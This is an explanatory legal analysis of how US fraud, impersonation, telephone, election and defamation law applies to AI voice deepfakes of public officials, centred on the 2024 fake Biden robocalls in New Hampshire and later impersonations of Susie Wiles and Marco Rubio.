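# Legal Remedies for AI Impersonation of Public Officials in the United States

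## What the law can reach, and what free speech protects

A deepfake is a realistic recording, image or video, usually made with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Public officials are easy subjects because hours of their speech are freely available and listeners already know their voices. Deepfakes of American officials have appeared in phone calls to voters, campaign ads, private messages to other officials and foreign propaganda. No single American statute covers all of these uses, so prosecutors, regulators and the officials themselves rely on old laws against fraud and impersonation, telephone rules, newer state election laws, state-law rights over a person's name and voice, and sanctions against foreigners.

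Most of these laws raise problems under the First Amendment, which limits how both the federal government and the states can restrict speech. Many of the newer state laws also protect only candidates, so they may not help a governor who is not running for office.

### One voice, three uses

Take an invented governor, Ellen Marsh, and suppose that someone has made a good clone of her voice.

On a Friday night, a caller uses the clone to phone the state's emergency warehouse and order forty generators sent to a private address. A clerk sends them. That same week, a political committee that opposes Marsh releases an advertisement in which the cloned voice promises to close the state's rural hospitals. Marsh has never said this, but the committee sincerely believes that her budget would close them. A comedian also posts a clip in which the cloned voice sings a love song to the state's potholes.

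The software may be identical in all three cases. The warehouse call is the plainest example of synthetic impersonation. The caller uses a deepfake to make the clerk believe that the real person is speaking, and the clerk acts on authority the caller does not have. The call has a victim and causes a loss. Forty years ago, a prosecutor would have charged a caller who did the same thing by mimicking the voice without software.

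The hospital advertisement may also deceive people, and it is also synthetic impersonation if voters take it for a real recording. But it is part of an argument about how Marsh governs. To punish it, an official who may be Marsh's ally or rival has to decide that a claim about the governor is false enough, and harmful enough, to be illegal. Judges are suspicious of giving officials that power. The pothole song doesn't raise this problem because nobody comes away from it believing something false about the governor.

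Real cases are harder to classify. The fake Biden robocalls before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary deceived people by telephone, but they were also speech about an election. A joke can lose its context when strangers repost it. The parody video that led to the lawsuit over California's ban on election deepfakes used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris and was close to the line between satire and false quotation.

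### Who can act, and how fast

| Remedy | Who can start it | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | A federal or state prosecutor | Charges can follow quickly once investigators know who made the fake; trial and appeal take years |
| Agency fine | A regulator, such as the Federal Communications Commission for telephone calls | Usually months to impose, and longer to collect |
| Private lawsuit | The official whom the fake depicts, or someone else whom it injured | An emergency court order can come within days; damages take years |
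| Removal by a platform | The platform, on its own initiative or after a complaint | Minutes to days |
| Sanctions | The federal government, mainly the Treasury Department, against foreign people and organisations | The day of the announcement, often long after the fake has spread |

A case over a forged letter from a congressman's office gives a sense of how long prosecution can take. The Justice Department announced a one-count indictment in May 2012 in *California Woman Indicted for Allegedly Impersonating a Congressional Aide*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction in September 2014 in *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel*. The letter's author was known, but with a cloned voice, investigators may first have to find the caller.

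Emergency orders are slower in practice than on paper because judges are very reluctant to silence a speaker before a trial. Removal by the platform is therefore the only remedy in the table that is regularly fast enough to keep up with a fake, but the official has little power to compel it. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, which shields it from most liability for that material. The statute also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, but it does not shield them from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

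In the hypothetical case, Marsh can sue the committee that made the hospital advertisement, but she can usually only ask the site that carries it to take it down.

### A lie is not illegal just because it is a lie

The First Amendment can protect deliberate falsehoods, as the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). At a public meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely claimed to be a retired marine and to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made false claims to military decorations a crime, with up to a year in prison for lies about that medal. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the statute, and six of the nine justices voted to strike it down.

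Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the six justices, began from a short list of categories of speech that governments may restrict for its content, including defamation, fraud, incitement, true threats and speech integral to a crime. Falsehood in general has never been on the list. Kennedy worried that if lying about medals could be a crime at any time and in any place, a legislature could make lying a crime on an endless list of other subjects. He also thought that ordinary rebuttal had worked. People ridiculed Alvarez online, the local press reported the lie, and a fellow board member called for Alvarez to resign.

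Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, supplied the other two votes using a different test. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which weighs the harm a law does to speech against the good it does and asks whether a narrower law would work. The Act still failed because it covered boasts in bars and family conversations as readily as lies that hurt someone. No single test won a majority, so a lawyer defending a new law on false speech has to plan for both tests.

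Breyer's remarks on politics bear directly on the hospital advertisement. He wrote that a false statement in a campaign is more likely to change what people do, which strengthens the case for regulation. But he also considered prosecution more dangerous there, because it could swing an election and prosecutors can choose whose lies to pursue. Breyer did not conclude that every such law must fail. He mentioned, without endorsing them, lower-court decisions that upheld narrow rules, including a Michigan ban on campaign material that falsely claims a candidate is the incumbent.

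Congress responded with a narrower law. The Stolen Valor Act of 2013 made it a crime to lie about military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to D. L. Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*.

It is unclear how far Kennedy's faith in rebuttal applies to deepfakes. Alvarez spoke to a room, and anyone could check his claim against the roll of medal recipients. Breyer suggested that a public register of awards might serve the statute's purpose. No register exists that could show a governor did not say something, and a fake released on the eve of a vote leaves hardly any time for a denial. Those facts would help a state argue that it needs a law against some election deepfakes, but they do not answer Breyer's concern about selective prosecution, which is if anything more serious in the last days of a campaign.

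### Why fraud and false personation survive

In *Alvarez*, the government pointed out that many laws already punish lying, including section 912 of the federal criminal code, which bans impersonating a federal officer. Kennedy's opinion left those laws standing. The government may restrict lies told to commit fraud or to secure money or something else of value without violating the First Amendment. Bans on impersonating an officer protect the integrity of government processes, which Kennedy treated as an interest separate from preventing falsehood itself.

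Breyer's account is the more useful for sorting new cases because it identifies what such laws have in common. A fraud claim typically requires a false statement that mattered, a victim who relied on it, and an actual injury. Impersonation statutes typically require an act of impersonation beyond speech alone, and courts may ask whether the deceit led someone to do something they would not otherwise have done. These requirements protect most conversation, including most political argument, from the threat of punishment.

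The elements of section 912 fit this description. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.9 False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant falsely pretended to be a federal officer or employee and either acted in that role or used it to demand or obtain something of value.

Courts have applied the section to a letter on forged stationery, which gave the letter authority much as a cloned voice would give authority to a call. Susan Tomsha-Miguel, who ran a tax business in California, wrote the letter on a congressman's letterhead to calm a client worried about a dispute with the tax authorities. She signed it in the name of an aide who did not exist and faxed it over. According to Courthouse News, the appeals judges found that sending the letter was an act in the assumed role and rejected the free-speech defence, citing *Alvarez*.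 One of the three judges dissented.

Defendants have also failed when they challenged section 912 itself. A man who told people in a cinema that he was a US marshal, and showed the gun on his belt, argued that the section violated the First Amendment. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *U.S. v. Bonin* (2019), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the section protects government processes and is narrow enough to be constitutional.

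Governor Marsh is not a federal officer, so the warehouse call would fall under state law. State impersonation statutes have also survived free-speech challenges. In *United States v. Patrick Hancock* (2024), the Seventh Circuit rejected one against Indiana's false-impersonation law. The defendant had tried to pass as a police officer in a Costco, though the defence said he had meant only to give off the "passive appearance" of one.

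So the warehouse caller has no real constitutional defence, and the use of AI doesn't change that. The same statutes would be much harder to apply to the hospital advertisement, because the committee gives no orders and takes no official action in Marsh's name. It wants voters to think badly of her, and different legal rules cover that injury.

### When the official sues

Officials can sue for defamation when a false statement damages their reputation. The Supreme Court made such suits hard to win in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In March 1960 the newspaper printed a full-page advertisement for the civil rights movement that accused police in Montgomery, Alabama, of abuses. Some details were wrong. For instance, police had not "ringed" a college campus, and Martin Luther King had been arrested four times, not seven. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police,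 sued even though the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him the full $500,000 he claimed.

The justices reversed the award. They held that a public official cannot recover damages for a defamatory falsehood about official conduct without proving "actual malice" with "convincing clarity". Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false, and has little to do with spite. The justices reasoned that error is inevitable in free debate, and that critics who must guarantee every fact or face ruin will keep quiet even when they are right. It made no difference that the case was a private suit. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law, so a private suit could frighten speakers more than a prosecution would. Nor did it matter that the statement appeared in a paid advertisement.

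Deepfakes appear to satisfy this test easily. Whoever typed the words for Marsh's cloned voice knew that she had not spoken them, so the committee could hardly claim an honest mistake. It might still argue that the clip was an obvious dramatisation of her budget. Marsh would also have to show that the clip damaged her reputation, which a fake in which she merely announced the wrong polling hours might not do.

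The rule protects others in the chain far better. The *New York Times* had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but nobody checked them. The Supreme Court still found no actual malice, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing, and they had relied on the sponsors' good reputation. A station that broadcast the hospital advertisement without checking it could use much the same defence, and so could most people who passed it on.

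The Supreme Court gave parody its own protection in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983, *Hustler* ran a mock liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister and political commentator, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the foot of the page warned readers not to take it seriously. A jury found that nobody could reasonably read the advertisement as stating actual facts, which ended the libel claim, but it awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress.

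In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), all eight participating justices voted to set aside Jerry Falwell's award for emotional distress over a parody. The Court held that public figures and public officials cannot win such damages over a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that the parody was too outrageous to count as satire. The Court answered that outrageousness is a matter of taste, and that a jury could use that standard to punish opinions it disliked. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion also noted that political cartoons have long been harsh, citing an early one that portrayed George Washington as an ass.

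This decision protects the comedian with the pothole song. Realistic parody is less secure, because the protection applies only if nobody would reasonably take the piece as fact. Unlike a cartoon, a cloned voice can pass for a real recording, and the more convincing the clone, the more the parody relies on its content, its title or a label to show that it is a joke.

Both decisions also show that a lawsuit does little for an official who needs immediate help. Each case took about four years from publication to a Supreme Court ruling, and both plaintiffs lost.

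### Laws aimed at content, and laws that require a label

Because older remedies cover political deepfakes poorly, many states have written new laws specifically for them. Those laws are subject to a further rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), which concerned an Arizona town that regulated outdoor signs according to what they said. Political signs could be as large as 32 square feet and stay up for weeks. Signs directing people to a small church's Sunday service were limited to six square feet and could go up no more than twelve hours beforehand.

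The justices called the code content-based, meaning that it applied to speech because of its topic or message. Courts presume such laws unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test is the same even when the government's motives are good. Viewpoint-based laws, which single out one side's opinion, are a worse form of content discrimination. The town lost because its limits were badly underinclusive. It cited clutter and traffic safety as its reasons, yet it let larger signs with other messages stay up for much longer.

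A ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the months before an election is content-based in this sense, since officials must look at what a clip depicts to know whether the ban applies. States can plausibly claim a compelling interest in honest elections, but it is harder to show that the ban is narrowly tailored. A challenger will ask why the law covers AI-made clips but not misleading edits of real footage, and whether requiring a label would have been enough.

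Labeling rules have fared better in court, at least in one setting. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) ended limits on corporate election spending, but it also upheld rules that make sponsors identify themselves. The vote on that part was 8–1, as the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on campaign finance law, notes. The group Citizens United wanted to advertise a film attacking Hillary Clinton in spots of ten and thirty seconds, and it objected that a spoken disclaimer would use up four seconds of each. The Supreme Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which is less demanding than strict scrutiny and requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. It held that telling voters who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election was a sufficient interest, and that a disclaimer, unlike a ban, doesn't prevent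 anyone from speaking. The Court also rejected the objection that the rule covered broadcasts but not print or the internet, the kind of gap that led it to strike down the sign code in Gilbert.

States that require labels on AI-made political material rely on this reasoning, and it gives them a good argument, because a cloned voice misrepresents who is speaking. Opponents can reply that the 2010 disclaimers named a sponsor without altering the message, whereas a notice that a clip is fake is a comment on the message itself. Requiring a comedian to run that notice across the pothole song would force them to explain the joke.

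## The fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's urged them not to vote in that Tuesday's presidential primary. The AI-cloned voice had been commissioned by Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers for the Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

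A federal regulator fined Kramer, a group of voters sued him and won damages, and a jury acquitted him in a state criminal trial. He refuses to pay either the fine or the damages.

### How Kramer made the calls

In November 2023 Kramer asked an associate, the New Orleans magician Paul Carpenter, whether he could produce an AI recording in Biden's voice. Kramer sent him the script on January 19, two days before the calls. Carpenter later told NBC News that Kramer paid him $150 and that he had no idea his work would end up in a criminal investigation, Government Technology reported in *New Hampshire Judge Denies Dismissal of Biden Robocall Case*.

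The script appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) in the voters' lawsuit. The voice first accuses Republicans of pushing Democrats and independents into the Republican primary, then says "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite expression of Biden's. It tells listeners that it is important to "save your vote for the November election", that voting on Tuesday "only enables the Republicans in their quest to elect Donald Trump again", and that their votes will count in November instead.

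Telling people to save their vote implies that they have only one, so the message suggests, without saying so outright, that anyone who votes in the primary loses the right to vote in November. That is false, and lawyers later argued over whether the implication was a threat or only misinformation.

Kramer also falsified the caller ID. He wanted a number with New Hampshire's 603 area code so that people would pick up, and he used Kathy Sullivan's without asking her. Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party, was chairing a political committee that urged Democrats to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. A voter who checked the number would have traced the call to one of Biden's best-known local supporters.

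The recording reached voters through three companies. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which leases calling equipment and software to campaigns. Voice Broadcasting used an affiliate, Life Corporation, which passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public telephone network. Before the calls went out, Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a line about how to opt out of future calls. Kramer agreed, and the line, in a different voice, told people to press two or call a number that belonged to Sullivan.

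Estimates of the number of calls vary. The court put it at approximately 10,000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) counted 9,581 by 7:12 that evening, out of about 25,000 numbers on Kramer's list. The plaintiffs attributed 13,235 calls to Lingo alone, a figure that apparently came from the company's subpoena response and that the FCC did not verify. The state attorney general's early estimate was 5,000 to 25,000.

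Investigators and plaintiffs relied on telephone and voting laws in the cases that followed. They did not use two federal laws that seem relevant, the ban on posing as a federal officer and the campaign-finance rule against fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate's campaign.

### The fine was for the false number

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them. In February 2024, a few weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. The FCC interpreted the existing law without creating a new offence, and confirmed that state attorneys general, who can also enforce the Act, could use it against cloned voices.

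The ruling probably changed little for the Biden call. Carpenter made the recording in advance and a machine played it, so the message was "prerecorded" whatever software produced the voice. The ruling matters more for systems that generate speech during the call and hold a conversation. The consent requirement also has a large gap, because FCC rules let political campaigns make prerecorded calls to landlines without consent, though not to cellphones. All three voters who later sued had received the call on a landline.

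The FCC's fine against Kramer relied on a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. When it proposed the $6 million fine in May 2024, the FCC (2024) explained that its rules prohibit knowingly causing the transmission of inaccurate caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain anything of value. A caller who hired a human impressionist and displayed Sullivan's number would have broken the same rule, but Kramer would not have broken it if he had used the cloned voice and shown his own number.

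The FCC made the penalty final in September 2024. It found that Kramer had knowingly falsified the number, had meant to defraud voters and deprive them of their vote in the primary, and had "acted without remorse". It raised the amount because his conduct was intentional and egregious.

Lingo's case concerned caller ID verification. Under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN, American carriers sign the calls they put onto the network to show other carriers how sure they are that the caller has a right to the number displayed. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest grade, an "A", without establishing any link between its customer and Sullivan's number, which made other carriers less likely to flag the calls as fake. The FCC, working with the state attorney general, ordered Lingo in February 2024 to stop carrying the suspicious traffic, and in May it proposed a $2 million fine.

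Lingo objected that the FCC was trying to impose new rules retroactively. In August 2024, Lingo settled, agreeing to pay $1 million and verify its customers more carefully, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters*.

### Why Kramer can ignore a $6 million order

The FCC's civil fines are called forfeitures. The agency first sends a "notice of apparent liability", a written accusation with a proposed fine, as it did to Kramer in May 2024. The recipient may reply in writing. If the reply doesn't persuade the FCC, the agency issues a forfeiture order, but it cannot collect the money itself.

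The recipient of an FCC fine can pay it and ask a federal appeals court to review the order, or do nothing. If the recipient doesn't pay, the FCC can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue but doesn't have to. In that suit, the government has to prove its case from the beginning, to a jury if the defendant wants one, and the FCC's findings have no effect.

The FCC's penalty scheme came before the Supreme Court in 2026, in a dispute about customers' location data. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in civil suits. They had a recent precedent in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its in-house judges.

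The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the companies, eight to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that no jury is necessary at the FCC stage because a forfeiture order does not oblige anyone to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission could garnish wages to collect its penalties, but the FCC cannot. The FCC charges no interest or late penalty on unpaid fines, and it cannot count them against the recipient in its other proceedings until a court has ordered payment.

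So the FCC can still issue fines through the same procedure, but it has much less leverage to make recipients pay. The Congressional Research Service, in its analysis *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), expects that more recipients may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues.

Kramer had already refused to pay when the ruling confirmed that he was entitled to refuse. There is no known report of a Justice Department suit against him, and the department has until September 2029 to file one. If it does sue, a jury will have to decide afresh whether he meant to defraud or harm anyone, and he could offer the explanation he gave at his criminal trial.

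Lingo was in a weaker position than Kramer, even though its fine was smaller. AT&T and Verizon told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to defy its main regulator, and that pressure is stronger on a small carrier whose business is connecting calls under FCC rules. A consultant who rents other people's equipment needs nothing from the FCC. The agency's penalties therefore work better on the companies that carry the calls than on the person who planned the fake.

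Political callers may soon face looser consent rules as well. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked for permission to make noncommercial political calls to cellphones in an artificial, prerecorded or AI-generated voice without the recipient's consent, according to a notice seeking public comment (FCC, 2026). The group argues that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech, and that automated calls would help it reach voters in more languages, according to the Associated Press report *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026).

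Tim Harper, who leads elections work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that campaigns would use the technology to target voters deceptively. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the request was still pending on October 20, 2026. Granting it would not legalise a call like Kramer's, because the caller ID rule and the laws against voter intimidation would still apply. But it would remove the simplest objection to such calls, that nobody agreed to receive them.

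### The criminal trial

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. Voter suppression means knowingly trying to deter someone from voting by using deceptive or misleading information, and it carries up to seven years in prison. Impersonating a candidate carries up to one year. The May 2024 indictments contained 13 counts of each offence. Eleven of each reached the jury, after the courts combined cases from several counties into one trial in Belknap County Superior Court in Laconia.

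Kramer admitted organising the calls. He testified that he wanted to give the public a wake-up call about AI, because he kept hearing from people who were using it in campaigns and worried that nobody regulated it. He said that acting on this was his New Year's resolution, and recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year."

Kramer also argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll rather than a real election. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional first place in the primary calendar, but the state held its primary in January anyway. Biden did not campaign or put his name on the ballot. However, he won through write-in votes, and the party eventually seated the state's delegates at its national convention.

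Kramer's claim that he meant the calls as a wake-up call about deception is an odd legal defence. He still deceived voters, and a good motive is not normally a defence to a charge of acting knowingly. The claim also fits poorly with his conduct, because a warning works only if people learn that it was one. Kramer concealed his role by using another person's telephone number and did not come forward until February 25, five weeks after the calls.

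The impersonation counts also had weaknesses. The script does not include the speaker's name, and a juror might have doubted that Biden was a candidate in a primary he had declined to enter.

In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts, as NHPR reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Attorney General John Formella said his office would keep working on the challenges AI poses for elections. Jurors don't give reasons, so it is impossible to know whether they believed Kramer about his motives, accepted the straw-poll argument or thought the risk of decades in prison was too harsh for one evening of calls. The verdict sets no precedent, so another New Hampshire prosecutor could bring the same charges over a fake in an ordinary primary, with the candidate's name on the ballot, and would have an easier case.

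### Douglass Mackey and the vote-by-text posts

Federal prosecutors had already won a conviction over a different lie about voting, but an appeals court overturned it. Douglass Mackey ran a popular pseudonymous Twitter account during the 2016 presidential campaign. Shortly before election day, he posted images that looked like Hillary Clinton advertisements and falsely told her supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors said that thousands of people had texted the number shown.

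No federal statute plainly bans lying to voters about how to vote, so prosecutors charged Mackey under section 241 of the federal criminal code. This civil-rights law, which dates from the years after the Civil War, makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure, oppress, threaten or intimidate someone in the exercise of a constitutional right. A Brooklyn jury convicted Mackey in March 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

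In July 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* and ordered an acquittal. The judges held that posting the images was not enough, even if Mackey meant to stop people from voting, because the crime requires an agreement with others to do so. The government had relied on private Twitter groups whose members discussed and shared such images, but it had not shown that Mackey saw the relevant messages, let alone joined in.

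The appeals court did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protected Mackey's posts. He would probably have had a weaker First Amendment argument than Xavier Alvarez, who lied about receiving a medal. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A false instruction to vote by text fits that description. A false suggestion that voting in a primary prevents someone from voting in November also fits, though somewhat less clearly.

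Mackey's conviction was overturned because the government had not proved a conspiracy. Kramer was acquitted even though the charges against him did not require one. A section 241 charge would also have been hard to prove in New Hampshire. Kramer plainly worked with other people, but prosecutors would have had to prove that at least one of them shared his aim of keeping people from voting. Carpenter said he did not know what would come of the recording, and the two calling companies said Kramer alone was responsible for its content.

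### Voters who were not fooled

In March 2024, two months after the calls, the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three individual voters sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court. They claimed that the defendants had violated the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, two New Hampshire statutes on political calls, and section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

Section 11(b) prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing anyone for voting or trying to vote, and it also prohibits attempts to do so. Victims need not prove a conspiracy. A friendly lie in a president's voice may not count as intimidation, and Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting asked the court to dismiss the case partly on that ground. They argued that the call was at most misinformation and that the plaintiffs admitted they had not been deceived.

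All three plaintiffs saw through the call and voted. James Fieseher of Dover recognised Biden's voice at once and thought the call was a campaign message. After 15 or 20 seconds he realised that it was urging him not to vote, concluded that it was AI, and hung up. Nancy Marashio of New London also thought the voice sounded like Biden's, but the message made no sense to her.

In March 2025, Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims. He adopted a definition of intimidation from a New York case over robocalls that had warned of legal, economic and physical consequences for people who voted by mail. The definition covers any message that a reasonable recipient, knowing the context, would take as a threat of injury, physical or not, meant to deter voting. McAuliffe found two threats in the Biden call: that a vote in the primary would cancel or dilute the listener's vote in November,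 and that it would undermine Biden's re-election.

The first threat is the stronger of the two. Losing a vote is a real injury, and a listener who believed the voice would have had a reason to stay home. The second looks much more like ordinary campaigning. Politicians often tell voters that a particular choice will help the opponent, and if that were a threat under section 11(b), the law would cover much protected speech. McAuliffe was deciding only whether the claims were plausible enough to continue, and he addressed the wording of the statute, not the First Amendment.

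McAuliffe also held that all three voters had standing, meaning a real injury that the court could remedy. Someone had unlawfully tried to intimidate them, even though the attempt was "clumsy and unsuccessful". The League's own standing was a closer question, because the Supreme Court had held in 2024 that an organisation cannot acquire standing merely by spending money to oppose something it dislikes. He found the League's case different because helping people to vote is part of its core work and the calls had directly interfered with it, for instance by forcing it to rewrite its voter website and produce new alerts.

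The New Hampshire statutes may not let officials sue when someone clones their voices. One requires a prerecorded political message to state, within the first 30 seconds, on whose behalf the call is made and who paid for it. The other forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call, including through false caller ID. Anyone "injured" by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. But in *O'Brien v. New Hampshire Democratic Party* (2014), the state's supreme court held that a candidate could not sue under the disclosure law just because a misleading robocall was about him. He had not received the call and had shown no injury of his own. Fieseher and Marashio could sue over the fake Biden call because it had interrupted their evenings, but Biden himself might have had trouble suing.

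The companies argued that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not require consent for political calls to landlines. McAuliffe did not decide whether this call qualified for that exemption. Even exempt calls must give people a working way to opt out, and Kathy Sullivan's number was plainly not one. The companies also denied that they had "initiated" the calls, the word the Act uses. McAuliffe noted that the FCC also holds other participants liable if they are deeply enough involved or knowingly let customers use their systems for illegal calls. Voice Broadcasting had suggested the opt-out line, which implied that it knew what the recording said.

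The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the defendants while the case continued. Fourteen months after the primary, McAuliffe denied it because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without it.

Once the claims survived, the companies settled. Lingo left the case by agreement on the day of the ruling. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting accepted the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) that May. They acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of section 11(b), and they agreed to change how they work:

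- Customers must sign a statement for every caller ID they use, and software checks each campaign against those statements.
- An employee listens to each recording before any call goes out.
- A customer who uses a false number or an intimidating message loses the contract without a refund, and the companies report the customer to the authorities.

The companies paid no damages, and each side covered its own legal costs. But a court can punish a breach as contempt. If these checks had existed in January 2024, someone at Voice Broadcasting would have had to approve the fake recording of President Biden telling people not to vote.

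### The judgment against Kramer

Kramer never answered the lawsuit and, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), apparently tried to avoid receiving the papers. The court entered a default against him in August 2024. A defendant in default concedes the facts alleged in the complaint, but the judge still checks whether those facts show a violation of the law. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, who prepared the recommendation for McAuliffe, concluded that they showed a violation on all four claims.

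The federal telephone law allows $500 for a violation and the two state laws allow $1,000 each, so each voter was entitled to $2,500. All three statutes permit or require a larger award for knowing violations, and Saint-Marc tripled the sum to $7,500. She relied on the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted knowingly, though those findings would have no effect if the Justice Department sued him to collect the fine.

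Kramer's acquittal did not help him in the civil case, which involved different statutes. The plaintiffs also only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not, while a criminal jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

The plaintiffs also wanted an order telling Kramer to obey the four laws. Saint-Marc rejected it as too vague and drafted one that described the forbidden conduct. Under her version, Kramer may not, anywhere in the United States:

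- run a deceptive and coercive robocall scheme that makes voters afraid or reluctant to vote;
- use automated dialling for election calls that carry a convincingly faked recording of someone, without that person's consent;
- falsify caller ID on election calls, or misrepresent where a campaign call comes from;
- send prerecorded political messages without naming who is behind them and who is paying.

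The court entered judgment on these terms on November 21, 2025. The League of Women Voters overstated the order's effect when it called it a landmark that would help to ensure "the voice on the line is genuine". The injunction binds Kramer, not other callers, and a ruling against an absent defendant carries little weight as precedent. Saint-Marc also assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under section 11(b). Federal courts disagree on whether they can or whether only the attorney general can enforce it.

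Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the $22,500. According to Insurance Journal, he said he had not responded to the suit because he had already been acquitted on 22 counts. But the default came ten months before the verdict.

### Why only the jury said no

Kramer contested only one of these proceedings, the criminal trial in Laconia, and he won it. Prosecutors there had to persuade a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a good deed. The FCC both accused him and decided whether he was liable. In the civil case nobody contested the complaint, so the judge did not hear his arguments that the calls were a wake-up call and that the primary was a straw poll.

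Even if Kramer had appeared in court, the straw-poll argument would have failed against most of the civil claims. A robocall with a useless opt-out is illegal whether or not the election counts, and leaving out who paid for a political message is a violation whatever the caller hoped to achieve. Plaintiffs have to prove far less for these violations than for voter suppression, but the penalties are also far smaller. The plaintiffs had sought up to $7,500 per call, which could have totaled tens of millions of dollars if every recipient had been able to claim, but only three people collected a judgment.

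That judgment is still a greater danger to Kramer than the $6 million fine, because it is already a court order to pay. The voters can seek to collect from his bank accounts or wages without first persuading the Justice Department to act. If he runs another fake campaign call, he will face a judge for contempt, and his motives will matter much less than they did to the jurors in Laconia.

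## The fake Marco Rubio messages and ordinary criminal law

Nobody has publicly identified the person who used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June 2025, whereas Steve Kramer admitted to the Biden calls within five weeks. As far as news reports show, prosecutors have charged no one over the Rubio messages. The case is still a good test of ordinary criminal law because the impostor was seeking something from a handful of powerful people, not campaigning. Depending on what the impostor wanted, three federal offences could apply: false personation of a federal officer, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft.

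### From Susie Wiles to Marco Rubio

A few weeks earlier, on May 29, 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a similar scheme, in which federal authorities were looking for someone impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor had reportedly used a contact list stolen from Wiles's personal phone, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from numbers that were not hers, and some heard a voice that sounded like Wiles, SecurityWeek reported. Government officials believed that the impostor had used AI to mimic her voice.

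The impostor asked one lawmaker to compile a list, according to Townhall's *Feds Are Investigating an Effort to Impersonate White House Chief of Staff*. Particle.news, which summarises other outlets' coverage, mentions lists of potential pardons and requests for cash transfers. FBI officials told the White House that they did not think a foreign nation was involved, according to the *Journal* passage quoted in Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff* (2025).

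The FBI had already warned the public on May 15 that, since April, people posing as senior officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former officials and their contacts. Some messages included a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service but actually gave the sender access to the target's account. The senders then targeted the trusted contacts they found in each stolen account.

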